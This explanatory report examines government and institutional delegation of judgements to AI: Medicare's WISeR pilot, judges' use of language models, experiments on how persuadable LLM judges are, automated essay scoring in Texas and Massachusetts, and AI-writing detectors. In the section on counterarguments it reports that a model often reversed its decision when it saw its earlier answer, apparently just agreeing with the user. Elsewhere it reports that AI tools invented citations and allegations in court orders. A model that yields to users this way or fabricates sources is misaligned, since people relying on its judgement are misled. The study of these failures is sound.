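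The evidence for the AI was much thinner, and CMS itself called it "nascent" in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The agency cited an estimate of how much manual work AI could automate, a private insurer's pilot that had sped up processing, and a survey in which 92% of insurers used AI, planned to, or planned to explore it. None of this evidence measures how often the software is wrong. Outsiders can't easily find out, because each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

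*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies during the first three months. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no letters at all. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks. These administrative failures don't show how well the AI judged the requests. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports complaints of patient harm in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS, but complaints can't establish how common the harm was.

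Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in October 2026. They compared the use of services in the pilot states and elsewhere, before and after it began. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
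| Other services under WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not included | −2% | +5% |

Injections fell by 15% and the other WISeR services by nearly 20%, after adjusting for trends elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the new requirement probably caused the drop. The effect weakened after the first three months.

Levin-Scherz, a physician, notes that most of these procedures have little value, so doing fewer of them could spare patients side effects and save money. But Neprash says in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the study doesn't yet show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the paperwork. Some doctors may stop requesting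 a treatment because it needs approval, and software that refused requests at random could also reduce the number of injections.

Members of Congress objected to WISeR before it launched. In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the programme to Congress before the notice took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The programme's current funding expires on 11 December, which gives its opponents another chance to stop it.

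### How much social pressure adds

Money and shortages of staff or time explain most of what happened in these five cases. Holmes traced Robodebt to a search for savings, and Michigan's auditors had estimated the cost of missed fraud before MiDAS existed. The Home Office faced a backlog and housing costs. Status could have played some part in each case, but it isn't needed to explain them.

Social pressure does more to explain WISeR. CMS cited how many private insurers were using or considering AI, which is weak evidence if those insurers were themselves following others. At the VA, the deadline explains the haste, but enthusiasm for AI may explain why DOGE wrote a script instead of having contract specialists start with the largest contracts. In both cases, the wish to save money came first, and social pressure at most influenced the choice of tool.

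The five cases were chosen partly because they involved savings, so they can't show how often savings targets lead agencies to automate decisions. Relying on official documents also skews the evidence towards the budget explanation, because officials seldom write that they want to look modern.

Agencies under budget pressure can still test AI tools before relying on them. The Home Office tested its tools under heavy cost pressure and said in its evaluation that it needed a larger sample to judge their value for money. The Canadian child welfare agency that worked with Moon and colleagues tried its language models on existing case notes, so no family's case depended on the models when they fell short.

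## When assistance becomes decision: language models in courts

Courts have backlogs and tight budgets too, but a judge has less freedom than an agency to hand over a decision. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award in a dispute between an association of care providers and the provincial health service. The arbitrator had relied on legal sources that AI had made up. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that, in the court's view, he had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

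Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, traces the ruling to an old principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it. An arbitrator may use a language model as a tool, but he breaches the principle if the model in effect decides the case and writes the reasons, because the parties chose him to decide. In this case, the invented sources exposed the delegation. If the arbitrator had checked the citations and replaced the false ones, he could have delegated just as much without anyone noticing.

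### One case file in five steps

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for £18,000 that she hasn't paid for an extension. She replies that the roof leaks, and that the builder agreed by phone to take £6,000 off the price. He says there was no call. The file is 600 pages long, and the judge has one morning to prepare, so she uses an AI assistant.

She first searches for anything about a discount. The assistant finds four emails but misses a fifth, in which the builder wrote that they would "sort something out at the end". The judge has no reason to look for it, because she can't tell that anything is missing. A search of the law can also narrow the case. If every result concerns whether people can change a contract by phone, she may not ask whether the leak alone entitles the homeowner to pay less.

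In a chronology, the entry "3 March: parties agree £6,000 reduction by phone" settles the main dispute in the case, while "3 March: homeowner says builder agreed £6,000 reduction" leaves it open. A judge skimming the chronology could easily miss the difference.

The assistant then summarises the witness statements. It reduces the builder's to a paragraph and drops his admission that he can't remember whether he phoned anyone that week. Such admissions matter when a judge assesses credibility, and a short summary is likely to leave them out.

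By now the judge leans towards the builder and asks the assistant to draft her reasons. When a judge writes her own reasons, she sometimes finds that they don't support the result, and changes her mind. The assistant could have written an equally fluent draft in favour of the homeowner, so a good draft doesn't test her view as writing the reasons herself would.

In the last step, the judge decides the outcome. Even if she never asks the assistant who should win, she relies on emails it selected and a chronology and summary it wrote. She may still decide correctly, but if she has read nothing else, the assistant has already settled much of the case.

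Judges have long relied on clerks to search, summarise and draft, and clerks can miss a relevant email in a 600-page case file. A good model that reads the whole file may well miss less than a tired clerk does. But a judge can ask a clerk why something was left out, and over a year the judge learns what to double-check. A widely used model's blind spots also affect every courtroom that uses it, rather than just the one where a clerk works.

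The chronology has little influence on the judge's decision if she reads the main documents first and uses it to find her way back to them. But if she starts with the summary, it may anchor her opinion more than she realises, as happened with the shoppers in the earlier experiment.

### What US federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how judges use AI. In December 2025, the researchers sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges in the courts they studied. Of the 112 who replied, about 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Respondents used tools made for lawyers more than general chatbots.

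The researchers also asked what judges used AI for.

| Use in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 51% |

Fifteen judges who chose the last answer had also reported using a particular AI tool. They may have forgotten a tool they rarely used, or may not have thought of a research database with AI features as AI.

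Only two judges said they used AI to make decisions. But research and document review come early in a case and affect what the judge later considers, so the table doesn't show how much judgement these judges have delegated.

Judges' rules for their own staff vary widely. A third permit or encourage AI, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. In practice, the rules differ less than these categories suggest. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use it for legal research, and one who encourages it forbids its use to write orders or opinions. Both treat research as safe and writing as risky. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is a false sentence in a published ruling, but less sense if it is an email missed during research.

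Most judges have had little help deciding where to draw this line. Of those surveyed, 45.5% said their court administration had not offered AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. About three-quarters of those who knew training was offered had taken it.

The survey's random sample is a real strength, and Linna says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that he knows of no earlier survey of federal judges' AI use that had one. But 390 of the judges sampled didn't reply, and the margin of error, which the researchers put at about nine percentage points, covers only chance. The true share of sampled judges who had ever used AI at work could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 390 had, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges who use AI may have been keener to answer than others, or more reluctant to admit it. Only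 six appeal judges replied, too few to support conclusions about appeal courts. Judges may also not know what their clerks do, and use has probably grown in the year since the survey.

### Rulings that contained invented material

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI-generated errors, and both explained themselves to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Julien Neals of New Jersey said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission or telling anyone, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The tool had made up case law. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order in a civil rights case that named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants and described allegations not in the original complaint. An Oklahoma judge has also admitted citing cases that AI invented.

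Wingate's order is the more worrying of the two. Anyone with a legal database can confirm in a minute that a cited case doesn't exist, and software can check every citation automatically. To find an invented allegation, someone has to read the order against the complaint, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. One judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

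Canada may have had a similar case. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that did not exist. The judgment was for more than $120 million, and the defendants have appealed. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

These cases can't show how often AI leads judges into error. They came to light because someone noticed the mistakes, and courts issue many orders that nobody checks so closely. Judges also made mistakes before they had AI, and without an error rate from that time it isn't clear whether rulings have become less accurate. But the cases do show that a judge's signature doesn't guarantee that the judge has checked the text. In Neals's account, the court never decided to use AI; an intern did, and the review that should have caught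 the errors failed.

### Rules in Quebec and New York

Quebec's courts were working on rules for judges when the La Presse report made that work more urgent. On 4 September 2026 all of them, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, announced common guidelines. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) sets out the main points. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, to do some administrative work and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning, for assessing evidence or credibility, for deciding the outcome or for drafting those parts of a ruling. They must verify its output and remain responsible for every error.

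The ban applies to any use that has "the effect or purpose" of determining the outcome or interpreting disputed facts. The European court's reasoning on credit scores similarly depended on what the score did in practice. Under the Quebec guidelines, the judge in the builder's case could ask AI to find emails about a discount, but she could not rely on a chronology that treated the disputed phone call as a fact, even if all she wanted was a list of dates.

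AI's effect on a decision is the right thing to ask about, but a judge may struggle to assess it in her own case because she may wrongly believe that she made up her own mind. The guidelines advise judges who are in doubt not to use AI, but this helps only those who have doubts. The guidelines are also only recommendations, according to the courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026).

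Quebec's Superior Court had already tried to build such limits into software. From December 2025 to March 2026, it piloted nine specialised AI assistants with 22 volunteer judges. According to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), it configured the assistants to refuse to help with decisions, draft judgments, interpret legal texts or summarise long documents. Even so, 6 of the 19 judges who answered the final survey said they had used the assistants to summarise texts, though those texts may have been short. The court warned that such instructions would not stop a determined user.

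New York may go further by making it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or case law that don't exist. Under a bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026, the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. Hinchey hopes to pass the bill, which doesn't ban AI, in the 2027 session. New York's courts already require staff to complete a training course before using AI and limit them to approved tools.

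Such a law would give judges a strong reason to check citations, which is quick and worth doing. But the definition, as the Queens Daily Eagle describes it, covers invented law and not invented facts, so the law might not apply to an order like Wingate's. It also wouldn't stop a judge from letting a model weigh the evidence, as long as the judge then checked every citation.

### How far a better advocate can sway an AI judge

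If a judge asks a model who should win, the answer depends partly on how well each side has argued. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and together wrote 1,200 arguments. All except GPT-4o, along with several other models, then acted as judges, in 20 set-ups that differed in the model's size and how much reasoning it did. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and named a winner.

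The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so over many trials no advocate had stronger cases on average. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win about half the time. A judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates is |m₁ − m₂| / (2n), where m₁ and m₂ are their numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, meaning its win rate is 25 percentage points above 50%.

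Every AI judge was persuadable to some degree. The table converts the scores back into win rates.

| AI judges | Stronger advocate, average over all pairs | Stronger advocate, most unequal pair |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 set-ups | 58–70% | 63–91% |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 60–63% | 66–79% |

The 91% figure is for a DeepSeek model. The stronger advocate had a much smaller advantage with the leading American models of late 2025, but it would still help a litigant who could afford the stronger advocate.

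Judges should be open to persuasion to some degree, since a judge whom no argument could move would not be giving the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis also deliberately chose hard cases, and in a close case the better argument may reasonably decide the result. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle said it is undesirable for advocacy to affect outcomes to this extent. He may be right, but the experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether they would have been harder to persuade. Two law graduates compared pairs of the arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. The AI judges found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest, so the AI judges may have responded to features that human lawyers don't value.

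A low score isn't always good either. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when the researchers set it to minimal reasoning. But it changed its decision in 58% of trials when they swapped the order in which it read the two sides, so it seems to have been close to guessing. The same swap changed 14–17% of GPT-5.1's decisions and 16–18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, about as much as that model's answers varied when it decided the same case repeatedly with no arguments.

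The researchers also tested how models respond to counterarguments, which is relevant to judges who argue with an AI assistant. They first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11–18% of cases when it saw only the argument, but in 55–66% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. A judge who challenges such a model and sees it change its answer might conclude that she has found a flaw in its reasoning, when it may only be agreeing with her. GPT-5.1, by contrast, switched less often when it could see its earlier decision.

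### The order of the evidence

The order of the evidence can also matter when there are no advocates. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had one block of evidence suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers varied which block came first and whether the model also gave a provisional rating halfway through. They collected 720 final ratings from each model and compared them with 715 from an earlier study of 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

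The table shows how much higher the average guilt rating was when the incriminating evidence came last instead of first.

| | One rating at the end | Provisional rating halfway, then a final one |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.84 | +1.77 |
| GPT-4o | +1.23 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.23 | +0.60 |

The evidence was the same in both orders, so ideally every figure would be zero. GPT-4o, from May 2024, did worse than people. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, shifted only a quarter to a third as much as people did. On this test, a court that wants consistent judgements has more reason to worry about its judges than about the newer model.

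The provisional rating increased the effect in both models, as it did in people. This matters for a court that uses AI in stages, because the chronology and summary a model writes may already favour one outcome before it drafts reasons.

Bessis and colleagues also tried to remove the shift by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the shift by about 0.3 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased it by about 0.4. No wording eliminated the shift in either model, so a court can't assume that a sensible-sounding instruction will help.

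Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, given how much the order effect shrank between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Both teams have published their materials, so a court could repeat the tests on the assistant it plans to use.

### Crown Court assistants and the case for speed

The Crown Court tries serious crimes in England and Wales, and nearly 80,000 cases were waiting there in late 2025. David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor, announced at London Tech Week in June 2026 that AI legal assistants would help the court's judges. The government said the assistants would support human decision-makers with research and case analysis. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing this work "is shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make", particularly when they are short of time.

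In most Crown Court trials a jury decides whether the defendant is guilty, but the judge rules on what evidence the jury may hear, sums up the case and passes sentence. If an AI assistant's analysis left out a weakness in a witness's account, and the judge relied on that analysis for the summing-up, the omission could influence jurors who did not know the judge had used an assistant.

There is still a serious case for using such assistants. While a trial is delayed, witnesses forget, some victims give up, and a defendant who may be innocent can be held in prison. A judge who prepares in two hours instead of three can start another case sooner. If an assistant makes few mistakes and the judge reads the important documents herself, refusing to use it keeps people waiting for no good reason.

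But saving time on a task doesn't always shorten the queue. Suppose a court receives and finishes 1,000 cases a month, with 10,000 waiting. Its judges spend a quarter of their working time on preparation and writing, and an assistant cuts that by a fifth, freeing 5% of their working time. If they use all the freed time to hear more cases, the court finishes about 50 more a month, and after a year the queue is down to about 9,400. If trials are waiting for barristers or courtrooms instead, the queue stays at 10,000.

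In Quebec's pilot, 13 of 17 judges reported moderate or significant time savings after two months. At the end, 16 of 19 said the assistants had helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 15 wanted the court to expand their use. About seven in ten sessions used the writing assistant or the translator, which are among the safer uses. But the judges were volunteers giving their own impressions. The Superior Court of Québec had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work, and its published measures don't include how long cases took. Nearly half the judges also said they had to do significant checking before they could use the output, which reduces the time saved.

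To find out whether assistants reduce delay, the Ministry of Justice could introduce them in some Crown Court centres before others, choosing the order at random. It could then compare how long cases take from charge to verdict, and how many cases each court finishes per sitting day. Judges' estimates of the time they save can't replace these figures.

Judging an assistant by speed alone would be dangerous, because one that leaves out half the evidence produces a shorter summary and saves more time. Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates a legal decision tool to measure how persuadable it is and disclose the result. The errors that matter most are harder to count, but a court could sample them. In one case in fifty, say, a second judge could prepare from the full file without the assistant, and a third could compare what the first two had missed. As with pretrial risk scores, this comparison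 has to cover the decisions judges make with the tool as well as the tool's output. The comparison would also give courts a human baseline. If judges who work from the full file overlook as much as those who use the assistant, the argument for waiting is much weaker.

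## What a valid score requires: grading and cheating detection in schools

Schools can measure marking errors more easily than courts can measure bad rulings, because several teachers can mark the same essay independently. Before a machine's mark replaces a teacher's, a school needs evidence that the machine agrees with trained markers about as closely as they agree with each other. It also needs evidence that the machine is equally accurate for different groups of pupils, that pupils can't raise their marks with tricks, and that the marks reflect the skill the essay is meant to test.

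### Agreement beyond chance

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, just as they made a model that never predicts reoffending look accurate. If a teacher passes 80 out of 100 essays, a machine that passes every essay agrees with the teacher 80% of the time.

Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Most research on essay marking uses quadratic weighted kappa, which also reflects the size of each disagreement. It squares the gap between the two marks, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

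weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of marks) / (average squared gap after shuffling one set at random)

If the average squared gap is 0.6 and shuffling raises it to 2.0, kappa is 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.7. Shuffling doesn't change the gap for the machine that passes everyone, so its kappa is 0.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual labels for levels of agreement, with 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as good. It also cites a preferred minimum of 0.70 between machine and human marks. That minimum is a convention, and in some subjects two human markers would also fall short of it.

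### Language models as markers

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. Most studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, and only three looked at elementary school pupils. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports one of the worst results. Several models agreed with university markers about as often as expected by chance, with kappas from −0.04 to 0.02.

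Two studies from 2026 found better but uneven agreement. Corsi and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in a study of three British universities. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

| Study | Essays tested | Weighted kappa with human marks |
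|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues, best method at each university | Cambridge, 106 | 0.616 |
| | Nottingham, 138 | 0.420 |
| | Manchester Metropolitan, 364 | 0.345 |
| Gayed | TOEFL, 12,100 | 0.702 |

Gayed's model had an advantage because it was trained on 480 human-marked essays written for the same kind of test. Corsi's models were given no marked examples, which matches how a lecturer would normally use a chatbot. The best method at Cambridge gave 63% of assignments the same degree class as the human marker, but the best at Manchester Metropolitan did so for only 37%.

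Like Corsi's models, Gayed's model bunched marks towards the middle. It put 42% of the essays examiners rated low and 27% of those they rated high into the medium band. So language models agree with human markers most on average essays and least on the essays that decide who fails and who gets a top grade.

Asking a second model to check the first may not fix this, because Corsi's three models all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that independent errors would produce. They also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Giving them the university's full marking criteria didn't improve any of them, and made Gemini worse. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks helped more, raising its kappa from 0.393 to 0.459. But a university needs marked essays of its own to work out the right correction.

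### Different groups of pupils

The TOEFL essays came from speakers of 11 languages, 1,100 for each. Gayed's model was about equally accurate for every language, putting between 76% and 80% of essays in the right band, but whether its errors were too high or too low varied by language. Among essays that examiners had rated low, it marked 52% of those by speakers of European languages too high, compared with 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Among essays that examiners had rated high, it agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

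Part of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, because the three bands are wide and German speakers' essays may have been nearer the top of each one. The model may also have responded to habits of style that the examiners ignored. Gayed's data can't separate these explanations. The leading commercial models may also behave differently.

Kappa is a poor way to compare groups. The model's agreement with examiners was about 76% for both German and Arabic speakers, but kappa was 0.53 for German speakers and 0.69 for Arabic speakers. Examiners had given low marks to very few of the German speakers' essays, and each disagreement reduces kappa more when marks vary little. A school should therefore compare the size and direction of each group's errors.

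### Gaming and the intended skill

Older scoring programs could match human marks while rewarding length and elaborate vocabulary, according to research that Corsi and colleagues cite. Their own results suggest that the problem persists. Sentence complexity and readability helped to predict the models' marks but had no detectable link to human marks. If the models do respond to sentence style, a student could raise her mark by rewording her sentences without improving a weak argument.

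A school can test whether an AI grader's marks depend on an essay's argument or just its length and vocabulary. It can take essays with agreed marks, pad some with long words and repetition, and shuffle the paragraphs of others. The padded essays should score no higher than the originals, and the shuffled ones should score lower.

Students also adapt to whoever marks their work. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thought she had once used AI to mark practice essays for the Texas state test so that her students could see how their "evaluator" would respond. Such practice is sensible preparation for the test, but it also teaches students to write for software.

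### Rescoring in Texas

Since December 2023, software has marked most of the written answers in STAAR, the Texas state tests. The scoring engine, which is not a chatbot, learns from about 3,000 answers that people have marked and gives new answers the marks a person would probably give. Texas had redesigned the tests to include six to seven times as many written answers, and the state estimated that using only human markers would cost up to $20 million more a year. According to The Austin Chronicle, the state hired roughly 15,000 markers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024.

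The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) did require the engine to agree with human markers as often as they agreed with each other, on answers it had not seen before. The agency checked this for every question, and also required the engine's marks to have a similar spread to the human markers'. People re-mark at least a quarter of the answers, plus any that the engine flags as borderline or unusual, and their mark replaces the engine's.

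The agency also ran a trial on test data from spring 2023, but posted the technical report only after publishing its description of the process that December. In April 2024 The Texas Tribune (2024) quoted a superintendent, Lori Rapp, who said districts had not had a detailed enough look at how the software worked. Texas had much better evidence than most institutions that hand over a judgement task, but it was slow to show schools that evidence.

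In Houston, most of the rise in zero-scoring essays that critics blamed on the engine came before it marked students' tests. Texas Public Radio (2024) reports that about 5% of fourth-graders there scored zero on the written part in 2021 and about 54% in 2023.

Texas school districts can pay to have a person mark an answer again. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports a steep rise in these requests. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), gives totals of 2,758 in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, about one in five of those it reviewed.

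These figures don't give the engine's error rate, because districts choose the tests they think deserve higher scores and a review can't lower a score. If a second marker would raise the marks of 20% of essays and lower those of another 20%, a review that can only raise marks would increase one score in five, even if the first marks were right on average. A Texas court made a related point in July 2025 when it rejected a lawsuit by several districts. The chief justice wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'" (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025).

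Of the scores that the state raised in 2026, software had given 58% and people had given 42%. Software scores about three-quarters of all answers, so human scores were overrepresented among those raised. This doesn't prove that people score less accurately, because they get the borderline answers and districts may have queried their scores more often.

In 2025, Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Normal variability in judging writing would rarely produce so many large changes, though that is how the agency explained such discrepancies to another district. To find out what happened, the state could have two people mark a random sample of third-grade answers without seeing the engine's marks.

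When one Dallas high school sent 59 tests for review, 22 scores rose, seven of them from a fail to a pass. Some of those students no longer had to take remedial English. A review costs $50 if the score doesn't change, and the principal doubted that many parents at his school would risk the money. Students are therefore more likely to keep a wrong score if their district doesn't pay for reviews.

### A teacher's discovery in Massachusetts

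In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of her pupils' scores on the state tests didn't match their essays. An assistant superintendent read three of the essays and thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

The state's testing contractor found that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The contractor had those essays marked again, and the state resolved the problem by early August, before families received full reports.

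Fewer than one essay in 500 was affected, which is a low error rate for any kind of marking. It is more worrying that a teacher found the fault and the state's own check apparently didn't. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, people mark 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8 again to check the software. If they choose that 10% at random, they should have seen about 140 of the faulty essays, but these would have been scattered among some 75,000 others and would hardly have changed the average agreement between the two scores. Requiring someone to investigate every gap of four points or more would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

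Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report mistakes, a useful safeguard that works only if a teacher still reads the essays. In grade 10, a person and the software each mark every essay, which costs more but provides a check on every student's score.

### Why accurate detectors still accuse the innocent

Schools and universities also use software to judge whether AI wrote a student's work. These detectors look for patterns of style and return a score or a label. Unlike a mark for an essay, an accusation of cheating is a judgement about what the student did, which the text alone may not show. One student may have asked a chatbot for the whole essay, while another wrote her own and used a chatbot to correct her English, which her university may allow.

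Even when a detector is good, a large share of its accusations can be false, because that share depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 4% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 of those and 36 of the other 900, so 29% of its accusations are false. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 18 of them and about 39 of the other 980, so about two in three accusations are false, although the detector's error rates are the same.

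The table also shows a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* gives this rate for a widely used detector, based on a test on 800,000 papers from before 2019. Both columns assume the detector catches 90% of AI-written essays.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False accusations at a 4% false-alarm rate | False accusations at a 0.7% false-alarm rate |
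|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 of 470 (4%) | 4 of 454 (1%) |
| 100 | 36 of 126 (29%) | 6 of 96 (7%) |
| 20 | 39 of 57 (69%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |

A teacher rarely knows which row applies to her class. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's figures for October 2025 to April 2026. In that period, 53.6% of Australian submissions contained some AI writing, and in 10% of submissions AI had written more than 80% of the text. Turnitin measured this with its own software, so the figures include that software's mistakes. The share will also be much lower for an essay students write under supervision.

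A student's risk of being falsely accused by a detector grows with every assignment. If a detector wrongly flags 0.7% of human essays at random, an honest student who hands in 24 pieces of work has just over a 15% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, the errors probably fall more heavily on students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

### How accurate detectors are now

The leading detectors rarely mistake human writing for text that AI mostly wrote. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two of them on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was available. On the strictest settings, GPTZero wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%. Each applicant had written at least five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. They found no sign that the detectors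 wrongly flagged international applicants more often, a concern that earlier research had raised. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two detectors made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, although a sample of 200 can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

People are much worse than good detectors at spotting AI-written text. Five admissions officers read a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. About a third of the essays they thought were AI-written were ones GPTZero had classed as human-written. A teacher's hunch is therefore weaker evidence than a flag from a good detector.

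Both detectors have a "mixed" label for text that is partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted this label as AI use, the share of applicants wrongly flagged rose to between 3% and 12%, depending on the year and settings. A university that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will accuse many more innocent people.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested the same two detectors on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When a model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. But when AI-written versions were run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. A student who openly uses AI to polish her own work may thus be more likely to be flagged than one who submits a disguised chatbot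 essay. The study used abstracts rather than student essays, and its rewriting went beyond correcting grammar, so classroom rates may differ.

### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described by Y94 (2025). The university used a detector from Turnitin, which warned that the tool might be wrong and that nobody should punish a student on its result alone. RNZ (2025) reports that emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. When a paramedic student asked for further evidence, the university sent him his own assignment without the detector's highlighting.

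Students could face consequences before any finding. Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student, waited six months for the investigation to end. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs.

The number of false accusations is unknown. An AI summary on NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating* (2025) mistakenly treated all of the nearly 6,000 cases as wrongful. The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigating. But a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was weak, and some students who couldn't prove their innocence may still have been innocent.

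The university stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it. This is a clear case of premature delegation, because a student could lose a job over a false accusation, the supplier had warned against relying on the tool alone, and the university had its own reasons to doubt it.

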